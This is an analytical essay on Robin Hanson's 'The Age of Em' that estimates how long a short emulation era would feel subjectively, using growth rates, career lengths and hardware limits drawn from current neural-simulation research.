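# How Long a Brief Era of Brain Emulations Would Last for the Minds Living in It

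## What brain emulations are and what is claimed about their era

Whole brain emulation is a proposed method of making an artificial mind by copying an existing one. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model of it cell by cell, and run the model. A good enough model would talk, remember and work much as that person does. Science fiction writers and futurists have discussed the idea for decades, often calling it "uploading", and have mostly asked whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

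In *The Age of Em* (2016, revised and expanded in 2018), Robin Hanson explores what a society full of such minds would look like. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who earlier spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. "Em" is Hanson's short form for a brain emulation. Hanson concludes that the emulation era, in which ems do most of the world's work, might last only a year or two by the calendar, but that many centuries would pass for the ems living in it.

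### From a brain to a program

In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson says engineers would need three things to emulate a brain: cheap, fast computers that do many things in parallel; a scan of a particular brain, fine enough to show which cells of which types connect to which others; and a model of how each type of cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out. They would need the cell models because a scan shows the brain only at a single moment. The McGovern Institute at MIT quotes one researcher's conclusion that a wiring diagram alone holds too little information to simulate a brain.

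Hanson compares brain emulation to moving old software onto a new computer. A programmer can study the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same job, or write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one so that the old program runs without anyone having to understand it. Brain emulation takes the second approach. People using it would need to know only how each kind of cell handles its signals, not how a brain comes up with a joke or a business plan. The alternative is de novo AI, which people engineer or train without copying a particular brain, as they do with today's language models.

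Hanson's *Introduction* to the book (2016) defines an em fairly loosely, as a computer model that processes signals according to the cell features and connections of one particular brain. The model is good enough if, given the same inputs, it produces nearly the same outputs as that brain would. People who follow the technology closely use a stricter definition. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on a person's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report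 that it had none.

The looser standard is enough for Hanson's economics, because an employer pays for work and need not care what goes on inside the worker. Anyone who argues that ems' lives matter morally will probably want the stricter standard.

No human emulation exists, or anything close to one. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain anyone has mapped down to individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* guesses that one is a few decades away. Some current projects sound closer to emulation than they are, because journalists and scientists use "digital twin" for more than one thing. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from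 roughly 100 people. Such a model might predict brain activity well, but it would not be an em, because nobody would have recorded the cells and connections of anyone's brain. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses the phrase for a re-creation of a single brain that can still learn and adapt, which is much closer to what Hanson has in mind.

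Hanson also assumes that ems would be black boxes. Their owners could turn them on and off, copy them, erase them, and run them fast or slow. Owners could make a limited set of tweaks but could not otherwise edit ems, so nobody could combine one person's musical skill with another person's memories. Most of the scenario follows from these operations, and the argument about time depends on the ability to run ems at different speeds.

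### Calendar time and subjective time

An em is a program, so its speed depends on its hardware. Faster hardware runs the same model through the same steps in less time. An em in suitably fast surroundings would find its own thoughts normal and everything outside very slow.

Two measures of time therefore come apart. Calendar time is what ordinary clocks measure. Subjective time is the time an em lives through at its own speed. The ratio between them is the em's speedup, the number of times faster than a human brain it runs:

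subjective time = calendar time × speedup

An em with a speedup of 1,000, which Hanson calls a kilo-em, lives through 1,000 days, or about 2.7 years, in one calendar day. It could start and finish a university degree between Monday morning and Wednesday morning. A retired em on cheap hardware, running at a thousandth of human speed, would experience a calendar year as just under nine hours.

The distinction also applies outside ethics. A critique of the book on Econlib (2016) uses it to warn that if ems live through years in a single day, even a small risk of conflict with humans in each em generation will add up quickly by the human calendar.

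### Hanson's scenario

Hanson guesses that ems will arrive within roughly a century, but the date matters less to the argument than the requirement that ems come before de novo AI reaches human level. Hanson expects de novo AI to be less than halfway to that level when ems appear, which would leave a period in which an emulated human is the best artificial worker available.

Copying then changes the labour market, because a firm can train one em for a job and make as many copies as it has hardware for. Each copy starts with the same skills, personality and memories, and diverges from the others only through its own experiences. Good human workers command high wages because they are scarce, which good ems would not be. As long as a copy earns more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to make another, and each new copy lowers the wage slightly. Hanson expects wages to fall until almost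 all are within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its supporting utilities.

Humans cannot live on such a wage, so they leave the workforce. Those with investments do well, because they begin the era owning the capital and the economy grows very fast. Those who can only earn money by working need insurance or charity. Ems do nearly all the work. Most have office jobs in virtual reality and work hard for at least half of their waking hours.

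The growth also comes from copying. Today's factories can make machines quickly, but they cannot make workers, and more machines are not worth much without more workers to use them. Factories could make workers if those workers were ems. Hanson thinks an economy that could expand its labour as quickly as its equipment might double in size every month or so, while ours takes about fifteen years.

A typical em in this world is a kilo-em, which runs at about a thousand times human speed. Some ems run faster, up to perhaps a million times human speed. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so a kilo-em costs about as much as a thousand ems at human speed. A kilo-em experiences about 83 years in a calendar month. Economic growth that looks frantic to humans outside would therefore look slow to the typical em, slower than economic growth looks to people now.

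The era of brain emulations, or ems, may last a year or two. Hanson writes that this could seem like several millennia to typical ems, although ems running exactly 1,000 times faster than humans would experience one or two. He does not predict what would follow. In *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he told Paula Klein of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that something else might happen, "I know not what".

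Em society as a whole would experience these centuries, but hardly any individual em would work through all of them. At any given moment, most ems would be what Hanson calls spurs, copies that an em splits off for a task of a few hours and that then end or retire to a much slower speed. Ems that carry on for longer would have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century before their minds became too inflexible to compete with younger ones.

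### The objection about the next machine

Some readers thought the book too weird, but the argument about subjective time is largely a reply to others who thought it not weird enough. They said that even if brain emulations came first, AI built from scratch would follow within a few hours, and so short an era would not deserve a book.

The argument for those hours is that once ems are cheap, somebody could make a million copies of the best AI researchers alive and run each copy at a million times human speed. Together, the copies would finish three centuries of research in a fraction of a second. Whoever built human-level de novo AI first would win an enormous prize, so somebody would surely pay to run them.

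Hanson does not believe that research speeds up like this, partly because so many fast ems would be ruinously expensive and partly because extra researchers bring diminishing returns. He measures the time until de novo AI in doublings of the economy instead of hours. If AI keeps improving at the same rate relative to everything else, a faster economy brings de novo AI sooner by the calendar, but the same number of doublings still has to happen first. He uses ten doublings as an illustration. Ems would run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so even if the era lasted only ten months for humans, ems would experience at least ten centuries, which is plenty of time for a culture to change beyond recognition.

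### The argument in numbered form

Hanson's reasoning is about how long the era would be. Joined to a moral claim about time, it becomes an argument that the era would matter:

1. Emulated minds run fast, typically at about 1,000 times human speed.
2. The emulation economy doubles fast, about once a calendar month.
3. Several doublings, perhaps ten, pass before de novo AI displaces the ems.
4. So the emulation era is long in subjective time, even though it is short by the calendar (from 1, 2 and 3).
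5. Subjective time, and not calendar time, is what counts when we ask how much a period of life matters.
6. So the emulation era matters, and much more than a year or two ordinarily would (from 4 and 5).

The fast doubling in premise 2 makes the era short, but taken alone it counts against step 4. If the economy doubled every three hours, ten doublings would give a kilo-em less than four years. The argument needs minds that run much faster than the economy grows, so premises 1 and 2 have to be accepted or rejected together. Premise 3, by contrast, rests on a forecast about AI that Hanson made in 2016, and later events bear on it more directly than on the other two.

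Hanson argues for every step through step 4, and then concludes only that the era is long enough to be worth studying, because a great deal happens in it. Hanson adds that understanding the em era should help anyone who wants to understand whatever comes next. This case does not include steps 5 and 6. In the *Introduction*, Hanson aims to foresee "what will be, rather than what should be", and told Klein more bluntly, "I'm not advocating for this world". Hanson also writes that, to most ems, it seems good to be an em. But that is a prediction about how ems would feel about their lives, and it leaves open how much weight anyone else should give to a life that goes by a thousand times faster than a human one.

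Premise 5 comes from other writers, who were considering the ethics of artificial minds in general, not the length of Hanson's era. It also assumes that emulations feel something, which the formula for subjective time does not establish. Multiplying calendar time by a speedup gives a number for any program, including one that feels nothing. The critic at Econlib asks why mere simulations would be conscious, and Hanson, in the talk, calls the question fascinating and sets it aside. A reader who shares the critic's doubt could accept step 4, with its centuries of work and cultural change, and still see no reason to accept step 6.

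## How the estimate of subjective duration is calculated

The centuries in step 4 of the argument come from multiplying three numbers:

subjective length = number of doublings × doubling time × speedup

Multiplying the number of doublings by the time each one takes gives the era's calendar length, and multiplying that by the emulations' speed relative to humans gives its subjective length. Hanson's ten monthly doublings take 0.83 years, which is about 830 subjective years at 1,000 times human speed.

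The estimate is proportional to each of the three inputs. Hanson also considers five doublings, in case ems help AI research advance twice as fast as other fields, and twenty, in case half of the economy's growth comes from making more ems. At a month per doubling and 1,000 times human speed, five doublings give about 420 subjective years and twenty give about 1,670.

Other people's versions of the figure vary more. The Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), a review from a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, says that most ems live through a thousand years in two calendar years, which is only 500 times human speed. In a comment on *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, a forum thread about another of Hanson's talks, a reader describes ems that live 500 years in a month. That is 6,000 times human speed, and at that rate ten months would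 last 5,000 years. Both are loose paraphrases, but they show how much the result depends on the assumed speed.

### One career per doubling

A second way to reach the estimate of centuries starts from career length. Hanson expects typical ems to fit a career of one subjective century into each doubling of the economy, so that what they learn early stays useful until they retire.

On this route the speed follows from the length of the career and the doubling time:

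speedup = career length ÷ doubling time

Fitting a century into a month takes a speedup of 1,200, which Hanson rounds down to 1,000. In the talk, he says that a month at that speed is "a century for them", though it is about 83 years. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he introduces 1,000 as the speed at which an em lives through roughly a century in one doubling and then needs to retire. The speed of 1,000 is therefore partly a result of the monthly doubling, and a different doubling time would probably change it.

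Substituting this speedup into the original formula makes the doubling time cancel:

subjective length = number of doublings × doubling time × (career length ÷ doubling time) = number of doublings × career length

If speed adjusts to growth in this way, a slower economy lengthens the era in calendar time but not in subjective time for the ems. If ems run at 1,000 times human speed whatever the economy does, slower growth lengthens the era on both measures. The table shows both cases for ten doublings. Its last row is for an economy that grows only twice as fast as today's.

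| Doubling time | Era by the calendar | Speed that fits a century into one doubling | Subjective length at that speed | Subjective length at a fixed speed of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10 months | 1,200 | 1,000 years | about 830 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 7.5 years | 75 years | about 13 | 1,000 years | 75,000 years |

Someone who finds a monthly doubling absurd can therefore still accept the estimate of centuries, because slower growth does not shorten the era for ems in either case. Faster growth could shorten it. The summary of the book on Hanson's website gives a doubling time of a few weeks. If the economy doubled every week, ems would have to run at 5,200 times human speed to experience a century per doubling. If they could run at no more than 1,000 times human speed, an era of ten doublings would last ten weeks and give them about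 190 years.

The calculation so far assumes a fixed number of doublings. If the era instead lasts a fixed amount of calendar time, slower growth gives ems less subjective time. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a looser forecast by Hanson, in which the economy doubles "every few months or faster" and might enter yet another growth mode within a year or two. If the economy doubled every three months, there would be four to eight doublings in that time, and ems that experienced a century per doubling would get 400 to 800 subjective years. With monthly doublings, they would get 1,200 to 2,400.

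The two speed assumptions in the table are also extremes. Ems must run at some minimum speed to fit a career into one doubling of the economy, but that minimum doesn't keep them from running faster. Hanson argues that signal delays limit their speed, because fast ems notice the delays when they talk unless they are close together. His guess of 1,000 balances those delays against the risk that jobs change soon after ems have trained for them. In a slower economy, jobs would change less often and the delays would be just as annoying, so ems would probably slow down. But they might not slow to 100 in an economy that doubled every year. If they settled at 350, for example, the era would last 3,500 subjective years.

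### How growth would look to an em

The same arithmetic gives the growth rate that ems would experience. If the economy doubles every month, a kilo-em would see it double once in 83 subjective years, or grow about 0.8% a year. Hanson's figure for today's economy is one doubling in about 15 years, or 4.7% a year. That is somewhat high, since world output has lately grown at about 3% a year, but even at that rate an economy doubles in about 23 years, much sooner than the kilo-em's 83.

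Over 40 years of work, someone in an economy that doubles every 15 years would see it grow more than sixfold. Over 40 subjective years, a kilo-em would see its economy grow by about 40%. Growth was even slower in the farming era, when Hanson estimates that the economy doubled roughly every thousand years, or grew 0.07% a year. The em would therefore experience faster growth than a medieval peasant did, but slower growth than we do.

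A human who owned a slice of the em economy might see it double in value every month, while a kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, would earn 0.8% per subjective year on the same investment. The commenter on *Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, who has ems living 500 years in a month, points out that a human who cashed out an investment after two weeks would be asking ems to honour a claim that, for them, was older than the United States is today.

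Hanson's conclusion that ems would find their world more stable than we find ours follows from his premises, but he comes close to assuming it. If ems choose their speed so that a century-long career fits into one doubling of the economy, they experience one doubling per century, or growth of about 0.7% a year, however fast the economy grows by the calendar. The conclusion is therefore only as believable as the claim about careers.

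### Why skills would go stale

Hanson ties careers to economic doublings because the economy today grows mainly through innovation. It doubles only once people have, on average, doubled their abilities across all its sectors. After a doubling, workers use methods quite different from those they trained on.

Because workers can retrain, Hanson also needs to claim that minds lose flexibility. He compares this to software becoming harder to change the more programmers have adapted it. As people age, they learn more slowly and rely more on what they already know, and ems would inherit this from the humans they copy. Hanson's usual guess for a career is a century, but the book summary is vaguer, with ems retiring within "a subjective few centuries". Two-century careers would double the estimate, to 2,000 years for ten doublings.

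Ems who need long training have a good reason to run fast, because the era would end before a very slow em could finish. Suppose an em at human speed began a four-year degree while the economy was doubling monthly. The degree would take 48 doublings, but an era of ten doublings would end before the em finished its first year. A kilo-em would complete the same degree in a day and a half, during which the economy would grow by about 3%.

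Ems may not need to run fast enough to fit a whole career into one doubling. A 45-year working life today spans three doublings at Hanson's rate of one every 15 years, and most people cope, with some retraining. If ems could also cope with one doubling every 15 subjective years, running at 180 times human speed would be enough for a monthly doubling. Ten doublings would then last 150 subjective years, and five would last 75, about one human lifetime.

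Hanson has a fair reply to this, since an em with a century-long career would see nearly seven doublings at that pace, and the economy would grow about a hundredfold between the em's training and retirement. Hanson also expects the em economy to eliminate less productive workers and practices more quickly than ours does. An employer today may keep a 60-year-old whose methods are out of date, partly because a replacement is expensive to find and train, but an em's employer could copy a younger version of the same person. I still consider 150 years a reasonable low estimate, because it is based on a pace of change that human minds have handled.

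It is also uncertain whether jobs change in step with growth. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) write that steam power and electricity dramatically disrupted the twentieth-century labour market, but over decades. They also find signs that change has sped up recently, including a rising share of jobs in science and engineering and stalled growth in low-paid service work. Hanson treats growth over the same period as roughly steady. If both are right, the labour market can change faster or slower while the economy doubles at the same rate. This is weak evidence against Hanson, because it concerns which jobs people hold, and the skills a job requires can change while the number of people doing it stays the same.

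A bigger problem for the estimate is that Hanson expects em growth to depend more on adding inputs, and less on innovation, than growth does today. A firm that doubles its output by running twice as many copies of the same accountant does not change what an accountant needs to know. If half of all growth came from copying, skills would become outdated half as much with each doubling of the economy, and a century-long career could span two doublings. Ems could then run at 600 times human speed instead of 1,200.

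This affects the case with twenty doublings, which relies on that kind of growth. Twenty doublings would give 2,000 subjective years at one career per doubling, but only 1,000, the same as before, at one career per two doublings. The extra doublings would lengthen the era to twenty calendar months but add no subjective time for the ems, unless they kept running at the higher speed for some other reason.

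### Shorter careers and other reasons to run fast

Career length affects the subjective length of the era only if it affects the speed at which ems run. Suppose an em's mind stayed flexible for only 30 subjective years. Fitting one career into each monthly doubling would then require ems to run at 360 times human speed, and ten doublings would last 300 subjective years. If they ran at 1,000 times human speed, the era would still last about 830 subjective years, but it would span about 28 successive careers instead of eight.

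Employers might well choose the speed on other grounds. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so a subjective year of work costs about the same at any speed, and hardware costs alone are no reason to prefer fast ems or slow ones. Employers could also keep their workers' skills current without running them at 1,000 times human speed. A firm could train one em at very high speed, run copies of it slowly, and replace them with newly trained ones when their skills went out of date. It would lose the experience those copies had built up, which could be expensive, since Hanson expects most ems to be near a productivity peak at a subjective age of 50 or more.

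Spurs, the short-lived copies that do most of the work, weaken the link further. Many of their tasks take about a subjective hour. Even if a spur ran at human speed, the economy would grow by only about 0.1% in that hour, so the spur's skills would not have time to become outdated. Outdated skills are a concern only for the longer-lived ems that spurs are copied from. Spurs might still run at speeds similar to those of the longer-lived ems, because Hanson expects ems to cluster around common speeds so that they can talk to each other.

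Ems in some jobs would run faster or slower than the typical speed. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast, because a fast em can coordinate more tasks at once, while a slow em can do fewer tasks better. An em driving a slow truck could run slowly too. An em who dealt with humans all day would run at human speed and experience a ten-month era as ten months. A mega-em that ran for the whole era would experience it as about 830,000 years.

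*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) describes how Hanson estimated the speed of the slowest ems. Halving an em's speed roughly halves its computing bill but doesn't change its memory bill, so slowing down stops saving much money once memory is the main cost. Hanson's middle estimate of the speed at which this happens was a ten-billionth of human speed, with a range from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth. For an em running at the middle estimate, the ten-month era would last less than three thousandths of a second, and an em economy that survived for a thousand calendar years would last about three seconds.

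## How fast emulated minds could run

Hanson's typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human brain. Nobody has run a human emulation at any speed, so the evidence for that figure is indirect. Some of it comes from physics, since circuits work far faster than neurons. The rest comes from timed simulations of small or simplified brains, and the results so far are much less impressive.

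### Neurons and circuits

In the *Scales* chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson starts with signal speed. Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. If an emulation's hardware were the size of a human brain and signal delays were the only limit, the emulation could run at least a million times faster than a human.

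Circuits also respond faster than neurons. A neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits Hanson cites switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second, roughly ten billion times faster. A computer needs many switching cycles to calculate whether a neuron should fire. Hanson allows 10,000 cycles, enough for quite a complex parallel program, and the emulation would still run about a million times faster than a human.

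An em can run twice as fast without raising the cost of a subjective hour. A brain's 86 billion neurons all work at the same time, so engineers can divide the simulation among many processors. If each processor handles 1,000 neurons, the em's owner can double its speed by renting twice as many processors and giving each one 500 neurons. Each subjective hour then requires twice the hardware for half as long.

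Hanson expects the cost of running an em to stay roughly proportional to its speed, from at least a million times slower than human speed to at least a million times faster. He calls the highest speed at which this holds the "top cheap" speed. An em might be able to run faster than that, but each subjective hour would cost more. He adds that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling are expensive. Renting more processors is a better way to gain speed than raising the clock rate of the same ones, because chips generally use more energy per operation at higher clock rates.

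### How much computing a brain needs

The speed of an em on a given computer depends on how much computation the emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that estimates 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second for a human brain at human speed. The range is wide because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation has to include. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical speed of Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 graphics chips at the AI company xAI, at about 10^20 operations per second. Colossus could therefore run an em 100,000 times faster than a human at the low end of the range, but ten billion times slower at the high end.

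To get more usable numbers, Zanichelli and colleagues work out the requirements of two models. The simpler one uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. Each has a voltage that rises as signals arrive and then leaks away, and the neuron fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. This takes as few as 4 to 40 operations per neuron for each millisecond of brain time. The more detailed model divides each neuron into five compartments and calculates how ions flow through its membrane, using equations that can take more than a thousand operations per millisecond. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the report's companion website (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives round figures for mice and humans.

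| Brain | Neurons | Memory | Operations per second at biological speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | fits on one modern graphics chip | within reach of one modern graphics chip |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2 terabytes | 5–10 × 10^15 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1–3 petabytes | about 10^19 |

Based on the estimate for a human brain, the Colossus cluster could run one em at ten times human speed if it used its processors perfectly. Running a kilo-em, which thinks a thousand times faster than a human, would take a hundred such clusters.

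Even the more detailed of the two models omits glial cells, which support and influence neurons, neuromodulators, which are chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons behave, and the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. An em built this way could not form new memories, so it could not learn a job. A useful em therefore probably requires more than the table shows, although nobody knows how much more.

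Better software could lower the figure. Most simulations update every neuron and synapse at every step. An event-driven simulation updates them only when a signal arrives, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude or more.

### When more hardware stops helping

Dividing a brain among processors adds work, because neurons on different processors have to exchange signals. Simulators usually advance a model in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. The computer has one microsecond to finish each step at 100 times biological speed, and a tenth of a microsecond at 1,000 times.

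Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, review a decade of attempts to speed up one benchmark, a model of the roughly 77,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortical surface. They point out that a message between computers takes about 5 microseconds on an older network and 0.5 on a modern one, so at 100 times biological speed, messages alone could take up most or all of the time available for each simulation step. Graphics chips also take at least 2.5 microseconds to start each new piece of work. One popular simulator starts four pieces per step, which limits it to about ten times biological speed however powerful the chip is.

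Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues ran into the communication problem in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026). They simulated the same patch of cortex on four Graphcore processors, the fewest that could hold it, and reached a record 22.7 times biological speed. On eight processors, the simulation ran at 15.6 times biological speed at best, and each second of brain time took nearly three times as much processor time. For this small model, speed stopped rising in proportion to the number of processors at about 23 times biological speed.

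Larger models scale better because each processor has more to calculate between messages. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer. When they increased the number of machines from 4,608 to 18,432, the simulation ran at 94% of the speed it would have reached if speed had risen in proportion to the number of machines. A model of a quarter of the brain reached 90% over a sixteenfold increase in machines. A model of half the brain did well up to 9,216 machines but fell to 71% at 18,432, where communication took too long to finish while the processors were calculating.

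This is good evidence for Hanson's claim about cost, but it covers only a sixteenfold range, a small part of the trillionfold range from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed.

The computer's physical size also limits how fast an emulation can run. Hanson's millionfold speedup assumes hardware as small as a brain, but today's supercomputers fill halls. The fastest nerve fibres could carry a signal across a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 milliseconds. At half the speed of light, a signal would cross a 100-metre hall in about 0.7 microseconds, only about 1,900 times faster. Equipment along the way adds more delay. On LineShine, a single hop between machines takes 1.07 microseconds. A kilo-em spread across a hall would therefore be running close to the speed limit, and a mega-em would need hardware about as compact as a brain.

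Memory and networks are also improving more slowly than processors. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, but memory bandwidth only 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement takes about 13 years for processing, 29 for memory and 41 for the links between chips. Owners could partly compensate by renting more chips, but that would not shorten the delays between chips.

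Fast emulations would also need a lot of electricity. Schöfmann and colleagues' processors used about 13 billionths of a joule each time a signal reached a synapse. A real brain uses 17,000 to 700,000 times less energy per signal, according to biological estimates cited by Senk and colleagues. If Feng and colleagues' 100 trillion synapses each carried 3.2 signals a second, the average rate in the cortical patch, simulating a brain at human speed on those processors would take about 4 megawatts. A kilo-em would take 4 gigawatts, as much as several large nuclear reactors produce.

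That is less bad than it sounds, because the kilo-em would live through a subjective year in under nine hours. At either speed, a subjective year would take about 37 gigawatt-hours and cost nearly two million dollars at five cents per kilowatt-hour. Few workers' labor is worth that much a year, but a hundredfold improvement would cut the cost to about $18,000. Improvements of that size have happened before. Simulations of the patch in 2018 used between 36 and 750 times as much energy per signal as Schöfmann and colleagues' did, although the newer figure covers only the processors and some of the 2018 figures include the whole system.

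Hanson expects much more progress than this. He assumes ems would run on reversible hardware, which avoids erasing information and so can recover most of the energy that ordinary chips lose as heat. He thinks such ems would use much less energy than a human brain running at the same speed, and that their owners would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting the hardware.

### How fast simulations run today

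The cortical patch is the best benchmark for speed because many groups have competed on it. In 2018 the fastest simulation that Senk and colleagues list took 1.8 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity. By 2023 a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips had reached 20 times biological speed, and the 2026 record is only slightly higher. Senk and colleagues think specialised hardware could plausibly reach 100 times biological speed.

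BrainScaleS, a system developed at Heidelberg University, is already far faster. It gives each neuron its own analogue circuit and runs 10,000 times faster than biology, but only a scaled-down version of the patch fits on a chip. According to Schöfmann and colleagues, the current generation provides 256 synapses per neuron circuit, while neurons in the full model average 3,880, so the full patch would need more than 2,000 chips. Even the full patch has only about a millionth as many neurons as a human brain. BrainScaleS shows that circuits imitating neurons can run faster than a kilo-em would need, but not that billions of them can be connected at that speed.

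Large simulations have run much slower than real brains. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists several, including one with 1.86 billion neurons that used every node of Japan's K computer and took 41 minutes to simulate one second. In November 2025, the Allen Institute announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer. It has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and it is more detailed than the earlier simulations because it models the branches of each neuron separately. Neither the institute's announcement nor Feng and colleagues compare their simulation's speed with a living brain's, so the 2026 human-scale run is a record for size but is little evidence of how fast emulations could run.

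Nearly all of the speed records also come from simplified models. A faithful emulation would run slower on the same hardware, and not only because it needs more arithmetic. Feng and colleagues kept the synapses in their model fixed because they think there is too little evidence to model learning across a whole brain. Senk and colleagues expect learning to make any model more demanding to run, including the small patch.

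The simulations can also use shortcuts that would not work for an em. Feng and colleagues save memory by regenerating synapses from a random number generator when they are needed instead of storing them. In one test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22% of the original. The method works because the synapses are random. An em's synapses would have to match a particular person's, so the computer would have to store each of them and keep fetching them from memory, which is already one of the slowest parts of the process.

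The standard test of accuracy would not detect such a substitution. Researchers check the cortical patch by comparing statistics, such as how often neurons fire and how closely their firing is correlated, with those of a reference simulation. Senk and colleagues report that the correlations stay the same even if every synapse in a group is given the group's average strength. Neuroscientists generally think memories depend on differences in strength between synapses, so a simulation could pass the test after losing the person's memories.

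None of this rules out kilo-ems, but their speed is a forecast about future hardware. If ems could run at no more than 100 times human speed, ten monthly doublings would last 83 subjective years instead of 830. At the current record of 22.7 times, they would last 19 subjective years.

Hardware will probably have a long time to improve before the first human emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of Zanichelli and colleagues' findings, identifies the shortage of experimental data as the main barrier to better emulations, ahead of hardware and algorithms. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of even a fruit fly and a zebrafish, and a human emulation is much further off. If data remains the bottleneck, computers will keep getting faster while neuroscientists work on the scans, and the first human emulations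 might be able to run quickly soon after they are created.

### What would set an em's speed

Even with cheap, fast hardware, ems would have reasons not to run at top speed. One is that signal delays would make it harder to talk with distant ems. Hanson estimates that kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than humans, could meet naturally in virtual reality only if their hardware were within about 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes a tenth of a millisecond to travel that distance and back, which a kilo-em would experience as a tenth of a second, roughly the point at which people notice a lag. The distance shrinks as speed rises, so two mega-ems, running a million times faster than humans, would have to be within 15 metres.

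Running faster therefore adds land costs to hardware costs, because fast ems who work with many others have to crowd into expensive city centres. A slower em could run on cheaper land and still talk to the whole city. Hanson's choice of 1,000 times human speed is roughly the fastest that ems can run and still talk across a large city without moving their hardware. It is also roughly the speed at which a career fits into one doubling of the economy.

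Ems who do physical work would need bodies that suit their speed. A hand a thousandth of the usual size, moving at the usual speed, crosses its reach in a thousandth of the time, which feels normal to a kilo-em, whose mind runs a thousand times faster than a human's. Hanson therefore gives a kilo-em a body about a millimetre tall. Gravity would seem very weak to it, since a one-millimetre fall would take about 14 subjective seconds.

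Many processes would not speed up along with the ems. A chemical reaction that takes an hour would take a kilo-em six weeks of subjective time, and a 15-kilometre drive at 50 kilometres per hour would take 12 days. Hanson expects ems to make goods close to where they use them and to have very little interest in space travel. An em supervising a slow process could switch to slower hardware until the process finished, so some jobs would have slow workers even in a fast economy.

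### Fast managers and slow retirees

Hanson expects ems to cluster around speeds about a factor of eight apart. If one cluster is at 1,000 times human speed, the next two up would be at 8,000 and 64,000, and the next two down at 125 and about 16. Faster ems would have higher status, so the clusters would also work as social classes.

A manager running at 8,000 times human speed who supervised a team of kilo-ems would have eight hours to think for every hour the team worked. Programmers would also run fast, partly because software is hard to divide among many people. Hanson imagines very fast individuals or small teams spending their whole subjective lives on one system. A mega-em could spend a subjective century on it and finish in 53 minutes of clock time. Ems would also usually run faster during leisure than at work, presumably because a fast holiday gets them back to their jobs sooner.

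Retired ems would run slowly, since they would have no job to do and slowing down would cut their costs. But a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would need em civilisation to survive another thousand calendar years to experience one more subjective year.

The cost of memory sets a floor on how slow it makes sense to go:

cost per calendar hour = (cost of computing at human speed × speedup) + cost of memory

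Once the two parts of the cost are equal, slowing an em further saves less than half the bill. Grace explains that Hanson estimated this point from the prices of computing and memory at the time, because both had been falling at similar rates. An em that had run at his middle estimate, a ten-billionth of human speed, since the universe began would have experienced about a year. Grace gives figures of an hour for his slowest estimate and a thousand years for his fastest, but the fastest is a millionth of human speed, which works out to about 14,000 years.

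The floor would be much higher if an em had to stay in fast memory the whole time. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the American supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can perform 1.74 × 10^18 operations per second. By the estimates in the first table, an em running at human speed would need the processing power of almost six El Capitans but at most about half the memory of one. At somewhere between a tenth and a thirtieth of human speed, it would use equal shares of the machine's memory and processing power. Slowing it further would save little, because it would still need the same amount of memory.

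Retirees could avoid this by running in short bursts. An em could run at human speed for one second in every thousand and be stored on cheap disk the rest of the time. It would average a thousandth of human speed and need fast memory only while running, but its owner would have to pay to move petabytes of data back and forth.

With speeds this varied, a ten-month era would have no single subjective length:

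| Speedup | Who might run at it | Farthest partner for natural conversation | Subjective length of a ten-month era |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | retirees | anywhere on Earth | 7 hours |
| 1 | ems who deal with humans | 15,000 km | 10 months |
| 1,000 | typical workers | 15 km | 830 years |
| 8,000 | managers of typical workers | 1.9 km | 6,700 years |
| 1,000,000 | the fastest specialists | 15 m | 830,000 years |

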